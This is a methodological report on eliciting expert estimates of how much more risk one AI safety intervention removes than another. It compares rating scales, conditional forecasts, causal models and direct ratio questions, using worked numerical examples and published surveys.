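# Eliciting expert estimates of how much more one AI safety intervention reduces risk than another

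## What a ratio of risk reductions measures

AI safety interventions aim to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. They range from technical research on how models behave to laws that require companies to test their products. Funders, laboratories and governments have to choose among them, usually without any measurement of how much risk each one removes. Expert elicitation can help by asking people who know the field carefully worded questions and using their numerical answers as evidence. Here, the experts estimate a ratio of how much risk one intervention removes to how much another removes.

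In a hypothetical case, a funder has $10 million and two proposals, each asking for all of it. Programme A would pay outside auditors to examine AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Programme B would run a system through which companies and users report AI incidents, so that others can learn from them. The funder is worried about catastrophe, and no experiment can show which programme reduces that risk more. A trial could count the flaws that auditors find or the reports that users file, but not the catastrophes averted, because the catastrophe has never happened and there is only one world in which to run the programme.

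Reviews of the evidence offer the funder little help. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review of the science, noted that the effectiveness of current measures at preventing harm is often uncertain and varies across time and applications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The funder faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale and has to rely on somebody's judgement.

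### Baseline risk and the size of a reduction

The baseline risk, p0, is the probability of the bad outcome by a stated date if the funder adds neither programme. That probability is pA if the funder adds only A, and pB if it adds only B. The absolute risk reduction from A is p0 − pA, measured in percentage points or, for small amounts, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The proportional risk reduction from A is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline, (p0 − pA)/p0. If A brings a 10% risk down to 9%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point, or 100 basis points, and the proportional reduction is 10%.

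Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a "20% reduction" can mean a relative reduction, such as from 10% to 8%, or an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points, such as from 30% to 10%. Experts who interpret the phrase differently will answer different questions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model past its restrictions) and that the law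 required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the two safeguards together give an absolute risk reduction of 0.85 percentage points and a proportional reduction of 68%. Both reductions are measured from a baseline of 1.25% because that is the risk in the world where the safeguards would operate, although the institute uses the word "baseline" for the 0.3%. Because the 0.4% estimate assumes both safeguards, it can't be used to compare one with the other.

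For such a comparison, divide one absolute reduction by the other. This is the risk-reduction ratio:

R = (p0 − pA) / (p0 − pB)

An R of 4 means that A removes four times as much risk as B. Where an expert is unsure how large the reductions are, R divides one expected reduction by the other, which is a different quantity from the expected value of the ratio. If the programmes differ in price, the funder also wants the cost-effectiveness ratio, A's risk reduction per dollar divided by B's:

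K = R × (cost of B / cost of A)

Because both programmes cost $10 million, K equals R. If the audits had cost $20 million instead, an R of 4 would have given a K of 2. Both ratios apply to the programmes at their stated sizes, since doubling a programme's budget may not double the risk reduction.

Experts with medical training are likely to find these terms confusing, because in medicine "relative risk reduction" means what this report calls proportional risk reduction, which compares one treatment with no treatment. The University of Nottingham's teaching glossary defines it as the event rate in the control group minus the rate in the treated group, all divided by the control rate. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that cuts the three-year risk of hip fracture from 10% to 5%, a relative risk reduction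 of 50% and an absolute one of five percentage points. Calculating R would require a second drug, and if that drug cut the risk from 10% to 9%, R would be 5.

The format also affects how people judge a risk reduction. Across the 35 studies that Cochrane's reviewers pooled, readers judged the same benefit to be about 0.4 standard deviations larger when it was stated in relative rather than absolute terms, and found it about 0.7 standard deviations more persuasive. None of those studies involved policymakers, so we can only guess how large the effect would be on a funder. Still, a funder who hears only that A "cuts risk by 10%" should ask what the 10% is a percentage of.

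### Why disagreement about the risk can drop out

The main argument for asking about ratios is that experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on R. Suppose one expert puts baseline risk at 40%, falling to 36% with the audits and to 39% with incident reporting. A second expert puts it at 4%, falling to 3.6% and 3.9%.

| | Baseline risk | Risk with A | Risk with B | Reduction from A | Reduction from B | R |
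|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 36% | 39% | 4 points | 1 point | 4 |
| Second expert | 4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 4 |

The two experts give identical ratios, even though their estimates of the risk and of what each programme would achieve differ tenfold. A funder who has already decided to spend the $10 million on one of the two programmes can act on that agreement without settling whether the risk is 40%.

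Both experts think that A removes a tenth of whatever risk there is and that B removes a fortieth. Dividing one reduction by the other cancels the baseline, so R is the same whether the reductions are proportional or absolute. General pessimism about safety work cancels too. A third expert might accept the 40% but believe that both programmes are ten times weaker, with A bringing the risk to 39.6% and B to 39.9%, and R would still be 4.

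This is more useful the more experts disagree about the baseline, and they disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one prominent researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. Even among AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. With differences this large, an average of absolute reductions would mostly reflect who happened to be on the panel.

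Estimating a ratio also requires less agreement beforehand. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, which describes a small web tool for valuing things like research papers, notes that a person can judge how much more valuable one item is than another without first finding a unit that suits both. An expert with no settled probability of catastrophe may still have a view on whether audits reduce risk more than incident reporting does, and by roughly how much.

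Experts may still disagree about the ratio. A difference between them cancels out only if it scales both programmes' estimated risk reductions by the same factor, and one very common kind of disagreement does not.

### Experts who fear different catastrophes

Two experts can agree on the total risk and on how well each programme works against its own target, but give different ratios because they disagree about where the risk comes from. Suppose both put total risk at 10%. Both also think the audits (A) would remove a tenth of the risk that AI systems escape human control, while incident reporting (B) would remove a tenth of the risk that people use AI to cause a disaster, and that neither programme would affect the other risk. The first expert assigns eight of the ten percentage points to loss of control and two to misuse, so A removes 0.8 points, B removes 0.2, and R is 4. The second expert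 assigns two points to loss of control and eight to misuse, so R is 1/4, a sixteenth of the first expert's ratio.

This is likely to happen on real panels. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. These averages are rough, because about a tenth of the people invited replied and safety researchers made up 9% of the sample. The survey asked about beliefs, not interventions, but people who disagree about whether an off switch works would probably also disagree about the value of a programme that depends on it.

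So experts' estimates of R sometimes vary widely because they disagree about threats, even though they mostly agree about the programmes. An organiser who collects only the ratio cannot tell whether the experts disagree about threats or about programmes.

### Logarithms and the geometric mean

The last pair of experts also shows why people who work with ratios put them on a logarithmic scale. One expert answered 4 and the other 1/4. These are exact opposites, so a sensible average would be 1, meaning that the programmes tie, and averaging the logarithms gives that result. The ordinary average is 2.125, which makes A look more than twice as good as B. If the question instead asked how many times more risk B removes than A, the answers would become 1/4 and 4 and the same average would favour B, so the winner depends on which programme the question names first.

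The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 is raised to get that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The logarithms of 4 and 1/4 are about 0.6 and −0.6. Their average is 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1. Averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is also the nth root of the product of the n answers, here the square root of 4 × 1/4.

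Medical statisticians routinely put ratios on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and each is one order of magnitude. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) gives the example of a halving and a doubling, which should cancel out, but 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25. This happens because ratios below 1 must lie between 0 and 1, while ratios above 1 have no upper limit.

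### When one effect is near zero, or harmful

Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers, and R can be negative or undefined. The denominator of R is the risk that B removes. As it approaches zero, R grows without limit, so small disagreements about B produce large differences in R. In the invented figures below, A always removes 40 basis points.

| Risk that B removes (basis points) | R | B's effect as a share of A's |
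|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 |
| −10 (B adds risk) | −4 | −0.25 |

Nobody can tell a 0.1 basis point reduction in catastrophic risk from a 1 basis point reduction, but using the second instead of the first as the denominator lowers R from 400 to 40. Health economists' standard measure, the extra cost of a treatment divided by its extra benefit, has the same problem. *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of drugs for patients with severe lung failure, notes that when two drugs work about equally well, the calculation results in division by zero.

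The bottom row of the table is worse, because it looks like an ordinary number. Incident reporting could raise risk, for example by publishing details that attackers copy. If it adds 10 basis points while the audits remove 40, R is −4. If instead the audits add 40, perhaps by giving false reassurance, and incident reporting removes 10, R is also −4, but incident reporting is now the better programme. If both add risk, the audits 40 and incident reporting 10, R is 4 even though the audits are the worse choice. *Cost-effectiveness of chronic fatigue self-management versus usual care* estimated cost-effectiveness ratios but evaluated the treatment by its net benefit (the value of the effect minus the cost) for this sort of reason, since a negative ratio can leave it unclear which option is better. The web tool in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* avoids the problem by assuming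 that every item has positive value, which is more plausible for research papers than for interventions in an AI industry.

Choosing the denominator carefully solves part of the problem. In the last column of the table, the denominator is the larger and more dependable effect, so the ratios pass through zero to negative values without a jump. This works as long as the experts are confident that at least one of the programmes helps. If they are not, they have to say whether each programme raises or lowers risk before a ratio can be interpreted.

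### Whether either programme is worth its cost

R ranks the two programmes against each other and leaves open whether the funder should pay for either. Suppose the funder would give $20 million to remove one basis point of risk. One expert thinks the audits remove 4 basis points and incident reporting 1. At $10 million each, the audits come out $70 million ahead and incident reporting $10 million ahead. Another expert thinks the figures are 0.4 and 0.1. Now the audits lose $2 million and incident reporting loses $8 million, so the money should go elsewhere. Both experts gave an R of 4. (All these numbers are invented.)

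This is the same calculation as health economists' net benefit. One advantage over cost-effectiveness ratios, according to Eckermann (2024) in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, is that net benefit still ranks options properly when an effect is zero or changes sign. But it requires a monetary value for each unit of effect, and AI safety has no agreed value for a basis point of risk reduction. Eckermann argues that this threshold should come from the best alternative use of the money. The choice of threshold matters a great deal even in health, where there are decades of data. For the British health service, Eckermann's method gives £1,729 for a year of life in full health, while the services that new treatments actually displaced had been providing such years at £12,713 each.

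Thorstad's work on existential risk shows that the absolute value of a programme can change greatly while the ratio between two programmes' values barely changes. One published model of a $250 billion biosecurity effort put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, but left out all other extinction risks. When Thorstad added those, at a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, against a benchmark of about $100 for good global health programmes. In Thorstad's formula, the years of life gained are proportional to d/(r(r − d)), where r is the total risk per century and d is the amount that the programme removes from it in every century. When the formula for one programme is divided by the formula for another, the total risk almost cancels out. With r at 20% and reductions of 4 and 1 basis points, the first programme is worth 4.006 times as much as the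 second, which is almost exactly R, but both programmes could still be good or poor value for money.

A funder who is free to reject both proposals therefore also needs an absolute estimate of at least one proposal's risk reduction. One estimate is enough in principle, because multiplying B's risk reduction by R gives A's. However, any error in the estimate for B carries over in full to the estimate for A.

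## Choosing between ratings, conditional forecasts and direct ratios

A funder consulting experts about the audits and incident reporting must choose what to ask them. The experts could rate each programme on a scale. They could give conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or measure occurs, and the organiser could calculate R from those. Or they could answer an explicit-ratio question by estimating directly how many times more effective A is than B. If the risk is too complicated to judge as a whole, the organiser can also build a causal model, which splits the risk into steps, and ask for a number at each step.

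Ratings are the easiest of these to give, and several recent surveys of AI safety priorities used them. Unfortunately they don't produce a ratio.

### Ratings and rankings

Experts have already rated measures very similar to the funder's two programmes. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. The experts used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would be effective, and 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents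 and sharing security information would be.

Agreement percentages count the experts who think a measure works but don't show how well they think it works. Suppose ten experts all believe that incident reporting removes one basis point of risk, while five believe that audits remove 100 basis points and five believe that audits do nothing. If experts agree that a measure works whenever they expect any effect, incident reporting scores 100% and audits score 50%, even though audits remove 50 times as much risk on the panel's average estimates.

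Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions make sense in a study meant to inform European regulation, but they leave out much of what a funder with $10 million needs to know, including how many audits the money would pay for and whether companies would act on them. Several participants raised a similar worry, commenting that effectiveness depended on some large "ifs".

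The experts also picked the ten measures that they thought would work best in combination, and almost two-thirds included the audits. Experts could agree with all 27 separate statements, but picking only ten made them choose between measures and let them allow for overlap. Giving vetted researchers access to models, for instance, ranked higher on its own than in the combinations. Uuk and colleagues caution that such shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey. The survey was also long, with 108 ratings (27 measures against four risks) before the combinations and the optional comments. Of the 303 people the team approached, 76 finished and another 29 started but gave up.

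*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came closer to the funder's problem by specifying an amount of funding. It asked 53 experts about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, using two ratings from 1 to 5. "Importance" was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. "Tractability" was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score, out of 25, was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

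The idea behind the multiplication is a good one. If experts had estimated how much risk would disappear once researchers solved a problem, and what fraction of that benefit $10 million would buy, the product would have been the risk reduction from the money. Two percentage points times 5%, for example, is 0.1 percentage points. But the experts gave degrees of agreement, and the product of two degrees of agreement has no unit. A score of 20 does not mean twice the risk reduction of a score of 10, as becomes obvious when the same answers are numbered differently. Here are two invented research areas:

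| | Importance | Tractability | Score if answers run from 1 to 5 | Score if answers run from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area X | Strongly agree | Agree | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Area Y | Strongly agree | Disagree | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| X divided by Y | | | 2 | 3 |

Numbering the answers from 0 instead of 1 makes X three times as promising instead of twice as promising, although nobody changed an answer. It can also change the order of two areas. When the answers are multiplied, an area with answers of 5 and 1 beats an area with 2 and 2 by 5 points to 4. Numbered from 0, the same answers become 4 and 0 for the first area and 1 and 1 for the second, so the first area loses by 0 to 1.

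Large differences disappear at the top of the scale, and better numbering would not fix this. An expert might think that solving one problem would remove half the risk and that solving another would remove a twentieth. Both are significant reductions, so the expert may honestly answer "strongly agree" to both, and the ratings would not show the tenfold difference.

The small number of raters makes the ranking even less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly encouraged people to rate only areas they knew, but this left an average of about five assessments per area. The top area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, from three ratings of importance and four of tractability. All three importance ratings were 5. If one had been 4, the score would have been 19.83 and the area would have come third. The researchers describe the results as directional.

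The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders instead asked its 59 respondents whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for takeovers of power by people using AI and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI. Dividing the first by the second gives about −5.6, which is not a meaningful ratio. Answers on this scale depend on how much the respondent thinks each problem already receives, and one respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected how neglected each one was. So a respondent could give misaligned AI a negative score and still think that work on it removes more risk than anything else. The −0.14 also combines opposing views, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more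 resources for misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

More respondents would not solve these problems, and the largest recent exercise doesn't help for a different reason. The June 2026 Delphi study, in which 272 experts took part, did not ask which mitigations work. (In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.)

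Ratings are still an easy way to shorten a long list, provided the organiser treats close scores as ties. The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. Uuk and colleagues collected around 120 pages of comments, including a warning that incident reports could overwhelm the people who read them and complaints that auditors lack standard methods. A funder could use both points to describe the programmes more precisely before asking anyone for a ratio.

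### Conditional forecasts

With conditional forecasts, each expert gives the three probabilities in the formula for R, and the organiser calculates R from them. This requires only one more answer than there are interventions, and it gives the absolute reductions as well as the ratio. A programme that adds risk is also easy to spot, because it raises the forecast.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, used conditional forecasts from 46 experts and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone forecast the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then forecast it again under thirteen scenarios about what AI models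 could do by early 2026.

The experts' median forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. To study safeguards, the researchers asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both model protections and compulsory DNA and RNA screening, which reversed about nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI. The model protections included keeping the most advanced models proprietary and guarding them against jailbreaking.

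A comparison between the safeguards requires two more forecasts from each expert, one with only the model protections and one with only the screening. In an invented example, an expert puts the risk at 0.65% with the protections alone, 0.75% with screening alone and 0.4% with both. The reductions from 1.25% are 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points, so R is 1.2. Together the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 points, less than the 1.1-point sum of their separate reductions, because either one would stop some of the same attackers. If a government has already introduced screening, adding the protections removes a further 0.35 points, while adding screening to existing protections removes a further 0.25, which makes the ratio 1.4. Both ratios are correct under their own assumptions, so an organiser has to tell the experts which other safeguards to assume.

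Published medians can't replace the individual forecasts, even when there is a median for every scenario. In this invented panel, two experts give an R of 2 and one gives 1.5:

| | Baseline risk | Risk with A | Risk with B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Second expert | 6% | 5% | 5.5% | 2 |
| Third expert | 3% | 2% | 2.5% | 2 |
| Median forecast | 6% | 4% | 5.5% | 4, if calculated from the medians |

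The median expert's ratio is 2, but the medians of the forecasts imply a ratio of 4, which is higher than any expert's. The middle forecast in each column can come from a different person. Here the median baseline and the median risk with B are the second expert's, while the median risk with A is the first expert's. Subtracting the median risk with A from the median baseline therefore mixes the first expert's optimism about A with the second expert's baseline. The 0.85-point reduction in the biorisk study is also a difference between two medians, so it may not be the reduction that the median expert expected. An organiser should calculate R separately for each expert before combining the answers.

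Conditional forecasts are much less useful when the programmes are small. If an expert believes that baseline risk is 10%, that the audits would remove four basis points and that incident reporting would remove one, they should forecast 9.96% with the audits and 9.99% with incident reporting. Hardly anyone estimates the risk of catastrophe that precisely. An expert who rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent will give 10.0% for the baseline and for both programmes, which makes R zero divided by zero. The biorisk study avoided this because its questions were about national laws and industry-wide safeguards, which experts expected to cut the risk by more than half.

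A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of the measure. Governments are more likely to make screening compulsory after an attack or a near miss, so an expert who imagines a world with compulsory screening may be imagining a more dangerous world. The expert could then forecast a higher risk with screening than without it, even if they think screening helps. Telling experts why the measure happens (for example, a donor decides to pay for it and nothing else about the world changes) should remove most of this problem.

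Experts can also be wrong about when the condition will come true. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of them expected the AI abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Forecasters can also overestimate how much AI will help people. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that AI helped novices in a laboratory trial much less than forecasters had predicted.

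The mistake about dates makes the 0.3% baseline too low by the experts' own reasoning. A forecast that doesn't assume whether AI will have the ability by early 2026 averages the risk in both cases, weighted by how likely each is. An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability can think the ability at most 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Now that AI has the ability, that expert's risk estimate should be about 1.5%, five times higher, and absolute reductions measured from 0.3% are out of date. R may still be correct, but only if the ability raises the risks that the two programmes address by the same factor.

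### Causal models

Some experts can't estimate the risk of an epidemic or a loss of control but can estimate the chance of a step towards it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled only the risk that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model's six inputs are the number of people who might do this, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would succeed with the practical side of an attack, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimated the inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees and everyone else, then ran 100,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges.

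In the model, the annual chance of such an epidemic was 0.15%. It rose to about 1% in a scenario where AI could coach people through the laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards. The number of people able to carry out an attack rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rose only sevenfold. The newly capable people mostly had less training in biology, and Righetti assumed that they were less likely to try than people with doctorates. An expert asked for one overall number could easily miss this and assume that the risk also rose elevenfold.

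To compare interventions A and B, an organiser can run such a model three times: once with neither, once with A and once with B. All three runs should use the same random draws. Otherwise, chance differences between the runs could be larger than the effect of a small programme.

In the simplest case the organiser doesn't need the simulation. Suppose the risk is the product of several steps, and each programme affects only one of them. If A cuts its step by a fraction a, and B cuts a different step by a fraction b, the risk reductions are a × p0 and b × p0, so

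R = a / b

All the other inputs cancel out, including the ones that experts find hardest to estimate. Righetti considered the share of people who would attempt an attack particularly difficult, partly because public records miss many plots. A funder comparing two safeguards that don't change this share might not need to know it.

When the risk comes from several groups or threats, the organiser has to multiply each percentage cut by the share of the total risk it applies to. As an invented example, suppose novices account for 30% of the total risk and the audits would cut the risk from novices by 20%. Incident reporting would cut the risk from everyone by 3%. The audits then remove 6% of the total risk and incident reporting removes 3%, so R is 2.

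Splitting a risk into steps can mislead if the steps affect each other. In Righetti's model, raising the laboratory success rate of people with science degrees to 10% gave fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising their attempt rate to one in a million gave fewer than 33,000, and doing both gave more than 100,000. People may well be more willing to attempt something once AI makes it easier, so a safeguard that makes the work harder could also discourage attempts. A model that holds everything else fixed would then underestimate how much that safeguard reduces risk.

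Righetti also had six subject experts and five generalist forecasters review the model. They gave ranges for the inputs, saw what these implied, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from the model's. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The reviewers had already read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning, so their broad agreement with those estimates is weaker evidence than it would be from people who hadn't seen the draft. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing people and anchoring them.

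The reviewers' forecasts also illustrate the problem with medians. The median of all eleven rose sixfold, from 0.1% a year without the new AI abilities to 0.6% with them. The median of the six subject experts rose only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Including the other five reviewers doubled the apparent effect of AI because it halved the median forecast without the new abilities and left the median with them unchanged.

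Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours each, or some 55 hours in total, and paid $1,000 to each expert and $400 to each generalist, or $8,000 in total. All this work, on top of Righetti's own research, went into a model that leaves out anthrax, attacks by states and any loss of control over AI. A funder comparing audits with incident reporting would need to cover several of these threats, because leaving one out counts against whichever programme does more about it.

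SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a more general version of this approach in 2025. The modeller describes a way harm could occur, breaks it into quantities such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and estimates what each quantity would be without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each quantity, using AI models' scores on relevant tests as a guide. The modeller combines the results into an overall risk. The method is mainly designed to estimate how much risk AI adds. To use it for R, an organiser would also have to ask how much each intervention changes each quantity.

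### A factor of two in a pathway estimate

A causal model can be as short as one line of multiplication, and even then it is easy to get wrong. The researcher Nuño Sempere made a pathway estimate for GovAI, the research centre that published Righetti's report. A pathway estimate multiplies together the steps through which an organisation's work might reduce risk. Sempere's stated inputs were 12%, 30%, 90% and a rise from 50% to 55%. The rise is five percentage points, so the calculation should be

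0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

or about 16 basis points. The printed answer is 8.1 basis points, exactly half. That is the result if the 5% is read as a share of the original 50%, which makes the rise only 2.5 percentage points:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × (0.05 × 0.50) = 0.00081

Absolute and proportional changes can also be confused in the middle of a calculation, where the mistake is much harder to spot. A rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of 5 percentage points, or 10% proportionally. It is natural to record this in a spreadsheet as "up 5%", and another formula may then use 5% as the proportional change.

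This error can badly distort a comparison, even when experts disagree by factors of ten or more, because its size depends on the starting probability. In an invented example, the audits would raise the chance that companies fix a dangerous flaw from 50% to 55%, and incident reporting would raise the chance that regulators act in time from 10% to 15%. If the rest of the two pathways is identical, both programmes remove the same amount of risk and R is 1. If an expert makes the same mistake for both, the audits' five points become 2.5, incident reporting's five points become 0.5, and R becomes 5. If both pathways had started from 50%, the errors would have cancelled and R would have stayed at 1.

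The simplest precaution is to ask experts only for the probabilities before and after the intervention, and to calculate the change from those. It also helps to specify whether the probability is of success or failure, since raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% increases it by less than 6% in relative terms but halves the chance of failure.

### Direct ratios

An explicit-ratio question does not ask for probabilities. The expert who would have had to write 9.96% and 9.99% can answer that the audits remove four times as much risk. An effect of one basis point is as easy to express as an effect of ten percentage points, and the answer has a definite meaning, unlike a rating.

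For a longer list, each expert can compare every intervention with a single reference intervention. If an expert judges the audits to be worth 4 times the reference and another programme 2 times, the audits should be worth twice the other programme. The organiser can check whether the expert's answers are consistent by asking about that pair directly. Sempere has tried this kind of question with researchers, asking them to compare real AI safety grants.

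A funder still can't use a ratio to decide whether to reject both programmes. The ratio also doesn't show, as a causal model would, whether an expert who answers 4 has a low opinion of incident reporting or is not worried about the misuse it might catch. Experts may also give such ratios without being able to judge them well.

### Matching the method to the decision

The number of answers each method needs from an expert depends on how many measures are on the list. For a single risk and the 27 measures that Uuk and colleagues studied, the totals would be as follows.

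| Method | Answers from each expert | Gives R? | Gives absolute reductions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 27 | No | No |
| Conditional forecasts, one measure at a time | 28 | Yes, if the effects are large enough to show | Yes |
| Causal model with six inputs | At least 33 | Yes | Yes |
| Ratios to a reference intervention | 26 | Yes | No |
| Ratios for every pair | 351 | Yes, with many checks on consistency | No |

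The causal model needs six answers for the baseline and at least one for each measure. It would need several times as many if it treated different groups of people separately, as Righetti's model does. The differences in effort are larger than the differences in the number of answers, because agreeing with a statement takes seconds, whereas Righetti's reviewers had about five hours for a single risk.

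Ratings are useful early on, when a funder wants to drop the weak ideas from a list of dozens, but they aren't suited to choosing between two programmes that experts like about equally, such as the audits and incident reporting in Uuk's survey.

Conditional forecasts suit large measures, such as a law that applies to every AI company, and decisions about whether to act at all. They also suit cases where the funder wants to know how the answer would change if AI gained some new ability. But the effect of a $10 million programme will often be too small for forecasters to estimate reliably.

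A causal model is worth the effort when a lot of money is at stake, the steps that lead to harm are reasonably well understood, and the interventions act on different steps. It is also useful after a panel has disagreed. If one expert puts R at 4 and another at 1/4, having both fill in the same small model should show which inputs they disagree about, so further research can focus on those.

For two small programmes that compete for the same money, the best method to try first is an explicit-ratio question. The funder choosing between the audits and incident reporting should ask each expert whether each programme lowers the risk, then how many times more one lowers it than the other, and then what shares of the total risk come from loss of control and from misuse. If the funder might reject both programmes, the experts should also estimate the absolute reduction from whichever programme they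 find easier to judge. They should estimate it directly in basis points rather than forecast the whole risk a second time.

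## Defining the interventions and the risk before asking

An explicit-ratio question fits on one line, so experts fill in the missing details themselves. One expert may picture audits that a company has to pass before it can release a model, while another pictures voluntary inspections whose reports go unread. If the first answers 10 and the second answers 1, they may not disagree, because they are judging different interventions.

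Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, divide unclear wording into four types, all of which could easily occur in questions about AI safety interventions. The term "thorough audit" is vague. "Incident" is ambiguous, since it could mean a harm or a near miss. The value of incident reporting depends on context, such as whether the law already requires some reports. And "a $10 million programme" is underspecified, because it leaves out the number of audits the money buys.

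In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) tell researchers working on medical trials to define the patients, the treatment, the alternative to it and the outcome before writing questions for experts. A funder comparing AI safety programmes needs to define much the same things, plus a few more.

### The outcome and its date

Experts should be able to tell, at least in principle, whether the outcome they are asked about has happened. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, requires a quantity that somebody could observe, with a stated region, period and unit. The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic question met this standard by specifying a death toll and a year. The phrase "permanent human disempowerment" in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders does not meet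 it. One respondent didn't count any future in which human preferences still had a major influence as disempowerment, even if no present-day humans were left. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

A definition of catastrophe with several thresholds could easily distort the ratio between two interventions, because experts may have different harms in mind. In the June 2026 Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm. If audits mainly prevent mass deaths and incident reporting mainly prevents expensive failures, experts who think about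 deaths will rate audits higher, relative to incident reporting, than experts who think about money.

The date can also change R. Suppose the audits do most of their good while the grant lasts, but incident reporting becomes more useful as its database grows. By 2030, the audits might have removed 4 basis points of risk and incident reporting 1, so R would be 4. By 2040, each might have removed 5, so R would be 1. And if the question asks about risk "by 2035", a programme that only postpones a disaster from 2034 to 2036 counts as preventing it.

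### Who does the work, and what would happen anyway

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate risks with and without "pragmatic mitigations". They kept the description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning even specialists wouldn't know. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. That is tolerable in a study meant mainly to compare 24 risks, but a comparison of two programmes depends mostly on what each programme contains. An organiser can reduce the anchoring problem by describing what the money buys, such as 40 audits.

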